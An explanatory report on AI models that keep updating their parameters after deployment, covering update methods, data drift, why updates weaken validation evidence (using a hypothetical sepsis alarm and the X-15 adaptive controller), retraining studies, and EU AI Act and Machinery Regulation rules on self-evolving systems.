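# AI systems whose parameters change after deployment: risks, monitoring and change control

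## How the parameters of a deployed model change

Some AI systems keep changing after they are deployed. A machine-learning model computes its output from parameters, which are numbers set during training (in a neural network, chiefly the weights on its connections). Operators may let software adjust these numbers every few hours, or they may retrain the model themselves every few months. Updating helps a system adapt to changing conditions, but it also makes the system harder to vouch for, because test results apply to the version tested, which may have been replaced by the next morning.

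In this hypothetical example, a hospital runs an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm scores 200 patients a day, of whom 10 develop sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is initially 80%, so it flags eight of the 10. The hospital learns each patient's outcome five days after the score.

### Parameters, training and a single update

Engineers call the use of a trained model inference. A patient's heart rate, temperature and blood results go in, the arithmetic runs, and a risk score comes out; the parameters stay as they were. Training is the process that changes them. It needs examples with known answers, and it needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output was. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter rises. A small step in the opposite direction therefore lowers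 the loss:

**new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss**

In symbols this is θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where engineers choose the step size η, also known as the learning rate.

Suppose the alarm had only one parameter, w, and one input, x, such as a rescaled blood-lactate reading. It computes a risk score p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). With w = 0.2, a patient with x = 2 scores 0.60. Five days later the record shows that this patient developed sepsis, so the ideal score was 1. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, the gradient is (p − 1)x, or about −0.80. With a step size of 0.1, w rises from 0.20 to 0.28, and the same patient would now score 0.64.

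The update also changes other patients' scores. The score for a patient with x = 1 rises from 0.55 to 0.57, although the update used no data about that patient. A real network has millions or billions of parameters, and an update normally averages the gradient over a batch of cases, but a correction for one patient still changes other patients' scores because they depend on shared parameters.

The step size determines how far each update moves a model's parameters from their old values. Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case at Meta in *Memory Layer*. Their recommendation model for Instagram Reels stores a table with one vector, or list of numbers, for each video. They set the table's step size to 1 and define the gradient as the stored vector minus a newly computed one, so a single step replaces the old vector completely. The rest of the model learns from its ranking errors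 as usual.

Computing new parameters and deploying them are separate events. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, made this distinction in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. An algorithm first "learns" how to change its behaviour, and the "update" occurs when the new version is deployed. For example, a patient alarm whose model is retrained every night on a server works the same way on the ward until a new version is released.

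### From locked to continuous

The locked model is at one end of the range. The FDA defined it as an algorithm that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. This definition suits a risk score but works less well for text generators, many of which pick words partly at random and can answer the same question differently even when their parameters haven't changed. A more robust criterion is that the parameters stay fixed during use, so the same input always goes through the same function.

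Some deployed models change through scheduled retraining. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, describes a device as "primarily 'locked'" if its maker changes it once a year or less. At the other extreme is a device that adapts to new data continuously during use. Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing lung disease, is near the locked end. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker retrained it, tested it again on patients whose data had not been used in training, and released the update under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device.

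Retraining can change a model even when no drift in its inputs is detected. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis model retrained in steps on public hospital records. The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that retraining rebuilds from scratch without using gradients, so the update equation above covers many systems but not all. Over five rounds, each adding new patients from the same hospital, the training set doubled from 8,134 to 16,268 samples. The score used to detect input drift stayed at zero throughout. Each round still produced a different model, and sensitivity rose slightly, from 72.3% to between 74.2% and 75.3% depending on the round.

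At the far end, software updates the model after every case. Between the extremes, frequency alone describes a system poorly, and four questions do better:

- What triggers an update: a date, a fall in performance, the arrival of data, or somebody's decision?
- Which data does it use, and where do the correct answers come from?
- Does a person approve the result before it goes live?
- Do all copies change together, or does each change separately?

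The FDA asks makers to state in a change plan whether software or people carry out the changes, how often, and whether every device on the market gets the same change or each clinic gets its own. If each clinic gets its own, a product with one name and one version number may be a different model in every clinic that bought it. Some systems combine local and shared changes. In federated learning, which the FDA defines in its glossary of AI terms, each site trains on its own data and sends only its parameter changes to a central server, which combines them into one shared model.

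The hospital could run its sepsis alarm in any of the following ways.

| | Locked | Retrained quarterly | Updated nightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | The calendar | The calendar, every night |
| New cases in each update | None | About 18,000 patients, 900 of them with sepsis | 200 patients, 10 of them with sepsis |
| Approval | Once, before first use | Staff, each time | Software, unless the hospital adds a check |
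| Updates in a year | 0 | 4 | 365 |

Because outcomes take five days to become known, each update of the nightly version uses patients from five days earlier. At any moment, about 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis, have a score but no known outcome.

### Online, active and reinforcement learning

Online learning means updating parameters repeatedly from data that arrive while the system is in use. The nightly alarm is an example. The method needs answers as well as inputs, and the answers arrive later. *CS3* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that holds the record of each displayed item for a waiting period, to see whether the viewer responds, before training on it.

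Active learning is a different step, in which an algorithm chooses the cases people should label. Labels cost money and most cases would improve a model little, so the algorithm picks those likely to improve it most, often the ones about which the model is least certain. The hospital might have a senior doctor review the charts whose scores fall closest to the alarm threshold. The alarm's parameters change only when the model is trained on the reviewed charts, which may happen overnight, a year later or never. *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Defect Classification and Inspection* (Sun, Al Kontar and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence for a factory: a detector picks out what look like new types of defect, an inspection station labels them, and the classifier is then updated to include them.

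In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards instead of correct answers. It takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts toward actions that earn more reward. The rule that maps a situation to an action is called the policy, and in a neural network the parameters determine the policy. Unlike a label, which gives the correct output, a reward evaluates only the action taken. If a sepsis system receives a reward for raising an alarm, for example, the hospital can't determine from that reward what would have happened without the alarm.

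The categories overlap. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses reinforcement learning to train its autocomplete model on the suggestions that programmers accept or reject. Because this training happens while the feature is in use, it is also online learning.

### Changes that leave the parameters alone

A system's behavior can change even when its parameters do not. Many current products combine a language model with other components, such as a prompt of standing instructions, a stored memory of earlier conversations, and a search tool that adds documents to the model's input. If a hospital replaces the treatment protocol in its document store, an assistant that reads from the store will give new advice that afternoon, because the model's input has changed although the model has not. Such changes need their own controls, but they are easier to inspect and undo than parameter changes. A person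 can compare the old document with the new one, whereas it is much harder to work out the effect of a change to a billion weights by examining them.

The distinction between parameters and memory is not always clear. For every user, Wang and colleagues keep a running average of the vectors of items the user responded to, and feed it to the model as an input. The training process updates this average with a fixed formula rather than the gradient of the loss, but the average is stored on the same servers as the weights, so it can reasonably be called either memory or a parameter. The label matters less to an assessor than the fact that the model's output depends on numbers that keep changing while the system is in use.

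### Two kinds of drift

Operators take the trouble to update a model because a locked one tends to become less accurate as conditions change. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs a system receives. For example, if the hospital opens a cancer ward, the alarm starts to score many patients with weakened immune systems, who were rare in its training data. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the distribution of outcomes for a given input. If doctors begin to give antibiotics earlier, a fever and a racing pulse may lead to sepsis less often than before, even though patients arrive with the same symptoms.

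The hospital can detect covariate shift sooner than concept drift. It can compare today's inputs with last year's immediately, but to detect concept drift directly it needs outcomes, which means waiting five days and then collecting enough sepsis cases to tell a trend from chance. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that their own system's drift score registers only covariate shift.

### Where live updating is in use

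Online learning is well established in recommendation and advertising. According to *Rec-Distill* (2026), models in these industries generally train in batches on past data and then on a stream of new interactions. Wang and colleagues report that the full loop at Kuaishou, from displaying an item to putting new parameters into service, takes less than an hour and often about 30 minutes. Another Kuaishou system, which selects live-stream advertisements on a service with more than 400 million daily users, trains continually on small batches and copies the new parameters to its servers at intervals. *TAGR* (2026) reports that the model that picks the advertisements and the reward model that estimates their value both learn from the same stream of data. At Instagram Reels, Na and colleagues cut the time for a new video vector to reach the live system from around five minutes to around 20 seconds,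 though that figure applies only to the table of vectors and not to the whole network.

Some coding assistants now update their large language models in this way. In September 2025 Cursor reported handling more than 400 million autocomplete requests a day and releasing several new model versions a day. It said this was unusual because most other providers released a new model only every few months. The company has since extended the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the tests go well. In a live comparison, edits by the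 improved model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Factory inspection systems update less often and on far fewer examples. MVTec (2025), a German maker of machine-vision software, lists new lighting and new suppliers as typical reasons to retrain, and claims that five to ten images are usually enough. A person supplies the images and starts the update. According to MVTec's software manual, *Continual Learning*, the update can run on the device at the production line, so two cameras that started with the same model can end up with different ones.

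Almost all of these accounts come from companies describing their own systems. They show that live updating works at very large scale, but they are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere, because companies that don't update their deployed models have nothing to publish about it.

Medical devices are the main exception. The FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed products as generally locked. Advance permission to change is also rare. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had an approved change plan. A maker without a plan can still update a device, but a significant change then generally needs a new submission. Regulation partly explains why so few devices change. China does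 not allow adaptive learning in devices in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. In the EU, the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell a static model, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

The tasks themselves probably explain much of the remaining difference. An advertising system receives enormous amounts of outcome data within the hour, and a bad recommendation does little harm. The sepsis alarm receives only ten positive cases a day, each after a five-day delay, and a missed case can harm a patient.

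## Why an update weakens the evidence that a system is safe

A safety argument connects a claim to evidence by way of assumptions. For the hospital's sepsis alarm, the claim is that it flags about 80% of the patients who develop sepsis. The evidence is a validation study: before the alarm went live, staff ran it on the records of 1,000 patients with sepsis, and it flagged 800 of them. The study supports the claim only if several other things are true:

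- The model on the ward is the one that staff tested.
- Today's patients resemble the patients in the study.
- The alarm receives the same measurements, in the same units, as it did in the study.
- The study's records correctly show who had sepsis.

An update makes the assumption about the model false, because the 800 correct flags came from parameters that the hospital no longer uses. Drift undermines the assumption about patients, whether or not the parameters change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that engineers write such assumptions into a contract for each learned component, next to the properties its output should have. Engineers would then revise the contract along with the model and its training data, so that an old guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to a new version.

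### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Test results from before an update still have some value afterward. The two versions are probably similar, so the sensitivity measured on the old version is a reasonable guess at the sensitivity for the new one. But it remains a guess unless something limits how far the two versions can differ.

Even a small change in the parameters can move a patient's score from just above the alarm threshold to just below it, so it is better to limit the change in scores. Suppose the hospital could guarantee that an update moves no patient's score by more than 0.02, and that 30 of the 1,000 validation cases scored within 0.02 of the threshold. The update could then change at most 30 flags, so sensitivity on those 1,000 cases would stay between 77% and 83%. This limit weakens as updates accumulate, because ten of them could move a score by 0.2, and far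 more patients score within 0.2 of the threshold. Such guarantees are also hard to get for large models because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, formal proof scales badly.

The hospital could instead run each new version on the 1,000 stored cases. This would test the new parameters directly, though only on past patients. The results would become less trustworthy if the hospital kept choosing versions by their scores on the same cases. The hospital could also run a new study of each version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* describes how researchers measured an updated commercial model's performance on live data at hospitals in several parts of the US, straight after each site switched to it. Such a study is feasible for a version that stays in service for months, but not for one that the hospital replaces the next morning.

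### What one day of use can establish

The number of cases a version meets limits how precisely anyone can know its sensitivity. If a detector flags a share p of n true cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

For the validation study, p is 0.8 and n is 1,000, which gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points. The true sensitivity is probably between 77.5% and 82.5%. A version that lasts one day is used on only 10 patients with sepsis. If it flags eight of them, the margin is 25 points. The formula is crude for small samples and puts the top of this range above 100%. An exact method gives a range of 44% to 97%.

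| Time in service | Sepsis cases met | Approximate margin at 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 | ±25 points |
| One week | 70 | ±9.4 points |
| 30 days | 300 | ±4.5 points |
| 90 days | 900 | ±2.6 points |

With 10 cases, the hospital can't reliably tell a good version from a bad one. A version with a true sensitivity of 60% would still flag eight or more of its 10 patients about one time in six. A version as good as the original would flag six or fewer about one time in eight. Outcomes arrive five days late, so the hospital has updated the system several times before it can count any version's results.

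Pooling 100 days of outcomes would bring the margin of error back to about 2.5 points, but it would average over 100 different versions. If five of those versions flagged only half of their sepsis patients, the average would be 78.5%, which is hard to distinguish from 80%, yet the alarm would have missed 15 more patients than usual in total on those five days. Pooled results can support a claim about the update process and the typical version it produces, but they are much weaker evidence about the version currently running.

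### Incidents, copies and habits

Frequent updates also make incidents harder to investigate. If the alarm misses a patient who then dies, investigators will want to run the same readings through the exact parameters that were live at the time. If the hospital saved only the newest version, they can't repeat the calculation or easily tell a fault in the model from a fault in the data feed. Nightly updates mean storing 365 versions a year and recording which one scored each patient.

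The problem grows if copies learn separately. Twenty hospitals of the same size that share one locked alarm would collect 1,000 sepsis cases in five days, and if one hospital found a fault, it could warn the other 19. If each hospital's copy learned from its own patients every night, there would be 7,300 versions after a year. Staff at one hospital could not tell from another hospital's report whether their own copy had the same fault.

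People who use a system also learn how it tends to err. A nurse may know that an alarm goes off too often after surgery, and so take it less seriously for those patients. If an update corrects the fault and the nurse isn't told, the nurse will go on discounting alarms that are now right.

Finally, a bad update can affect many people before anyone reviews it. Cursor's autocomplete feature, for example, handles about 17 million requests an hour on average. A company that can release updates quickly can also withdraw a faulty one quickly, but only after somebody notices the fault.

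### The view from certification

In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) asked 26 engineers, researchers and assessors how change affects the certification of AI systems. The interviewees doubted that assessors would have time to examine a system's output between learning cycles. They also thought that retesting only the changed part was often not enough, because new data can affect behaviour anywhere in the system, and that assessors would therefore have to repeat the whole assessment after every round of learning.

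The interviewees distinguished systems that learn by themselves from ordinary software, even software that developers release many times a day. Developers of ordinary software know what they meant to change and test it before release. A system that learns by itself changes in response to data that nobody chose, and an assessor may struggle to tell whether the change is an improvement. Monitoring tools existed, but they were expensive and detected deviations only after they occurred. Many organisations avoided retraining, hoping that an unchanged system would remain safe.

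These are opinions from interviews that Brecker and colleagues held in 2022, and only four of the interviewees worked as assessors. The tools have had four years to improve since then. But tools are not the only reason time is short between updates. Even with better tools, the sepsis alarm would still get only 10 cases a day.

### The X-15's adaptive controller

Engineers met some of these problems long before machine learning was common. NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, between 1959 and 1968. One of the three X-15s had a controller that adjusted its own gains in flight. A gain determined how far the controller moved the tail surfaces to correct a given difference between the rotation the pilot commanded and the aircraft's actual rotation. The gain had to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain would make the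 aircraft oscillate in dense air.

The X-15's adaptive controller adjusted its gain without measuring the air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the system began to oscillate, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. NASA considered the aircraft with this controller better than the two fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. Pilots rated the two designs about equally in the other phases of flight.

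The oscillation was an imperfect guide. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could all drive the gain too low. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical controls delayed the fall in gain, which stayed at its maximum while the air thickened. Large or rapid commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, and the gain then rose past the stable level. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The designers had set upper and lower limits on the gain, but these did not limit the aircraft's behaviour in all conditions, because a value that was safe at high altitude could be far too high lower down.

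Pilots also lost cues they had learned to rely on. Lowering the landing gear normally disturbs an aircraft's balance, a sign to the pilot that the lever has worked. The controller cancelled this disturbance. NASA reported that pilots generally liked the automatic correction but felt somewhat uncomfortable without the familiar cues.

On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported malfunction lights and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept assuring him that the flight looked good. Thirty-six seconds after the last assurance, he reported a spin.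 The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that those oscillations caused the structural loads that destroyed the aircraft. But they trace the start of the accident to the arcing, and the arcing to managers' failure to require environmental tests of experimental equipment. They also fault the use of one display instrument in two different modes, and judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. Adams probably forgot to disengage the adaptive controller when he switched to manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillations.

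The X-15 accident is a poor basis for judging adaptive systems in general. It was the only fatal accident to a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight controller, according to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*. It is better evidence that a good record proves little when a system's settings depend on conditions at the time. The controller had come through 64 earlier flights, but none had combined that electrical fault, a spin and an inverted dive. Engineers continued to work on adaptive control after the accident. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes how the field moved toward adaptive systems designed and analysed for stability, and a controller planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15 design, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for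 Knowledge*.

### Locked models decay too

Locking a model protects only one assumption in the safety argument, that the model itself stays the same. Patients, treatments and measuring equipment continue to change, and a locked model's certificate can remain valid after the conditions in which assessors tested it have changed. Brecker and colleagues complain that regulators and assessors wrongly treat systems as safe because they are static. They cite the grocery service Instacart, whose model for suggesting substitute products fell from 93% to 61% accuracy in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought. Zillow's house-buying algorithm lost the company $304 million, which they blame on a failure to adjust to the housing market. Neither case included a comparison with an updated model, so it is unclear how much updating would have helped.

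Two Australian simulations compared updated models with locked ones. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital. Their model estimates each child's chance of admission from what staff know on arrival, and the sum of these chances predicts how many beds the hospital will need that day. The researchers trained the model on the first year of data, then simulated the next five years, comparing a locked copy with copies retrained at nine different intervals. They tested each copy only on visits later than its training data.

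In 2019 the locked model's predictions were wrong by an average of 2.73 beds a day. By 2024 the error was 10.6 beds, at a hospital that admitted about 38 emergency patients a day. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.47 beds to 1.78 over the same period. The averages over all five years show how much the interval mattered:

| Retraining | Average daily error, in beds |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
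| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The locked model remained fairly good at ranking patients. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random admitted child above a random discharged one, fell only from 0.852 to 0.799, compared with 0.838 for the weekly version in 2024. But it increasingly underestimated the risk of children likely to need a bed, which was a larger fault. In an alarm with a fixed threshold, such underestimates could leave high-risk patients unflagged even if the model still ranked patients fairly well.

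The other simulation covers a Perth hospital that treats both adults and children. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 later ones. The locked version's error averaged 7.42 beds a day, while retraining every three or six months reduced it to between 4.0 and 4.5. The error still grew over the six years, perhaps because each retraining used all past data and so gave recent changes little weight. Retraining reduced false predictions of admission but did not improve sensitivity, which was 65.6% for the locked model and about 65% for the retrained ones. A hospital concerned mainly with missed admissions would therefore have seen no improvement on that measure, even though the overall error fell.

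Both studies replayed old records, so the predictions could not influence doctors or alter the data used for later training. Both also spanned the pandemic, which probably made the locked models look worse than they would have in more typical years. Comparisons in live use are scarce because hospitals rarely update the models they deploy, as *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* notes.

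Results elsewhere are more mixed. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracks three models of surgical risk, all of which deteriorated between 2014 and 2023. Updating restored the accuracy and calibration (the match between predicted and actual rates) of the readmission model. For the death and pneumonia models, it stabilised calibration but did not restore accuracy. In fraud detection, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that a locked model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions did 6.4% to 9.5% better but also declined.

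Some locked models hardly decay. In *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, the original model performed about as well a year later as a retrained one and an incrementally updated one. Resistance rates had been fairly stable, so there was little new to learn. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, the performance of models in Hong Kong declined slowly. A model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.852 on patients from 2018, against 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data. A broader survey by Vela and colleagues found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites that figure but warns against reading it as a forecast for medical tools, and recommends finding the cause of a decline before retraining.

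Developers can also delay the choice. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, train clinical models to perform acceptably under the worst of a range of possible future drifts. Such a model should need fewer updates, but it is built to withstand only the drifts its designers considered.

### What a higher risk rating can mean

A higher risk rating for a system that keeps learning is justified if it means that test results become outdated sooner. The operator then has to renew the evidence more often, store every version and limit what an update can change. The rating shouldn't be taken to mean that the system will do more harm than a locked one. In the children's hospital, the locked model was less accurate in the long run, and by 2024 the difference was large.

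If the locked alarm's sensitivity slipped from 80% to 70%, it would miss one more patient a day. Staff could discover this from a few months of outcomes, because the alarm's parameters would be the same in every case. Nightly updating might prevent the slip, but the hospital could not show that any particular version was good. Monthly updating would give each version about 300 sepsis cases and a margin of error of 4.5 points. In the children's hospital study, monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly. If the sepsis alarm behaved similarly, the hospital could get most of the benefit of updating and have only 12 versions a year to account for instead of 365.

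## What laws, regulators and standards require of systems that keep learning

Laws and regulators differ on how much an approved AI system can change through learning before the approval no longer covers it. Under EU law, this depends largely on whether the maker planned the change in advance. China's medical-device regulator and Europe's aviation regulator accept only models that stay fixed in use, while US bank supervisors mostly let banks decide.

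### Planned and unplanned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. The sepsis alarm would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs such a check. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must put it through a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

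Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way counts as a new system and needs another conformity assessment.

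Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after it goes on sale, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The changes must also stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation.

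Suppose the maker of the sepsis alarm documented a plan to retrain the model every night by a fixed method, and committed to keeping its sensitivity above 75%. An update that followed the plan would need no new assessment. If the maker began feeding in doctors' notes as well, or an update lowered sensitivity to 65%, the exception would no longer apply. Article 43(4) does not specify how providers should show that each version stays within such limits, and showing this would be hard with so few sepsis cases a day.

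Under the same rule, if the hospital bought the alarm and retrained it in a way that amounted to a substantial modification, it would become the provider of the modified system, with a provider's obligations.

### Where a routine update ends

CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

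- The retailer uses the unchanged tool for every job it advertises.
- The retailer periodically retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications, which may shift its performance across demographic groups.
- The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model inside the tool with a newer one, which significantly affects its accuracy.

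The periodic retraining is closest to learning in service. If it made the tool less accurate for older applicants, for example, the tool might no longer meet the Act's requirements. Many engineers would still call the retraining maintenance, since the new data are of the same kind as the old. The change of settings could alter the shortlist more than retraining does, even though it involves no new code or training data.

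CERRE does not settle these cases, because the answer depends on what the first assessment covered. Providers can therefore choose how many future changes to describe at the outset. Describing a wide range will presumably require more evidence that all of them are acceptable. If a provider describes only a few, more of the later changes will require reassessment, and some of that work may fall on customers.

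The definition also applies to each system separately. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a separate ward alarm uses tighter thresholds for patients with high estimates. The model's maker recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarm now receives a different pattern of risk scores from the one used to validate it, and may perform worse. The update probably isn't a substantial modification of the first model, and the ward alarm hasn't been modified.

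A long series of small updates raises a similar problem, as each can be minor compared with the one before. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, consider checking periodically whether such updates have together become substantial. It also recommends that routine updates normally remain outside the regime, which would benefit companies that update their products often. Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project, although CERRE states that its authors work independently of its members. The periodic checks would add work for companies that update often, and they are the more important proposal for a system that updates every night.

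### Feedback loops and the start date

Under Article 15(4) of the Act, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operation. The Act calls these cycles feedback loops, and providers must take appropriate measures against any that remain. The recruitment tool could create such a loop if it learned from hiring decisions, because recruiters mostly interview the people it has ranked highly.

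The EU AI Act does not define "continue to learn". The phrase clearly covers a tool that updates itself every night. A provider whose staff retrain a tool once a year could argue that it isn't covered, even though the tool's earlier outputs would still shape its new training data. That reading would leave many feedback loops outside Article 15(4), though the Act's general requirements on data and accuracy would still apply.

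The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and guidance, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, in late 2027 and 2028. When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the EU had not yet formally adopted the package, and the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

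### Safety functions in machinery

Machine builders have less time, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It has specific rules for machine learning in safety functions, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody comes too close. These functions protect people, and their failure could increase a risk.

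The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) describes an annex listing the types of machinery that need special assessment procedures. A third party must assess products in the six Part A categories. Two of these categories are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. For a machine with a built-in system, the compulsory assessment covers only that system. The other four categories are mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated nail guns. Part B includes chainsaws, circular saws and devices that detect people. Makers of Part B products can assess them without a third party if they follow harmonised standards (official European technical standards) that cover all the relevant requirements.

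Article 6(7) sets the criteria for Part A. The Commission first judges how likely and how severe the harm from a category could be, taking into account matters such as how many people it could affect and whether they could avoid it. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- No harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant safety requirements.
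- Similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after protective measures.
- Makers repeatedly misapply the standards, and inspections by the authorities have not led to major improvements.
- Existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new type of machine or technology.

A category can therefore enter Part A without any record of accidents. The conditions that best fit machine learning are missing standards and uncertain methods, although the article does not give the reason for each listing. The Commission can later move a category to Part B, and it would have grounds to do so for self-evolving systems once good standards and reliable methods existed.

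### What a learning machine may change

The design requirements in section 1.2.1 of Annex III apply to control systems, and several of them bear directly on learning:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.
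- The machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way where that could be hazardous.
- A self-evolving machine designed to work with some autonomy must keep to its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time.
- Such a machine must be able to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems. These records must be kept for one year.
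- A log of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale must cover the five years after each upload.

These duties allow some learning in service. A robot could be allowed to learn a faster route within its permitted area, but not to stop closer to people if that might lead to an injury. This limit is hard to apply because almost any update to a neural network that detects people could make it miss somebody it used to detect. A cautious maker would therefore test every such update before it took effect, or allow learning only in functions that cannot affect safety.

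Before the sale, makers must also assess the hazards they can foresee from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve over its life. The European Union takes much the same approach here as in the AI Act, but its definition of a substantial modification is narrower for machinery. The change must be unplanned and must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Suppose an unplanned retraining made a person detector less reliable and the owner fixed this by restoring the old parameters. The risk would have increased for a time, but the change might not count as substantial because it required no new guard.

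### Two interpretations of "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that continue to learn in service, or it could cover any component whose behaviour comes from machine learning, even if its parameters never change after the sale. Most machine-learning components in use have fixed parameters, so compulsory third-party assessment would be the norm only under the broader interpretation.

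Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the broad interpretation. It says that regulators are concerned about complex, hard-to-predict behaviour, and that a trained network still behaves this way after its maker has fixed its parameters. Intertek refers to research and expert opinion but identifies neither. It also sells assessment services, and the broad interpretation would increase demand for them.

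The wording of the law favours the narrow interpretation, because in ordinary English something that has stopped changing is not evolving. The provisions on a machine's "learning phase" and on hazards from its later evolution also make most sense for machines that change after they are sold. The criteria in Article 6(7) support the broad interpretation better than Intertek's general appeal to complexity does, because missing standards and uncertain risk methods are also problems for locked networks.

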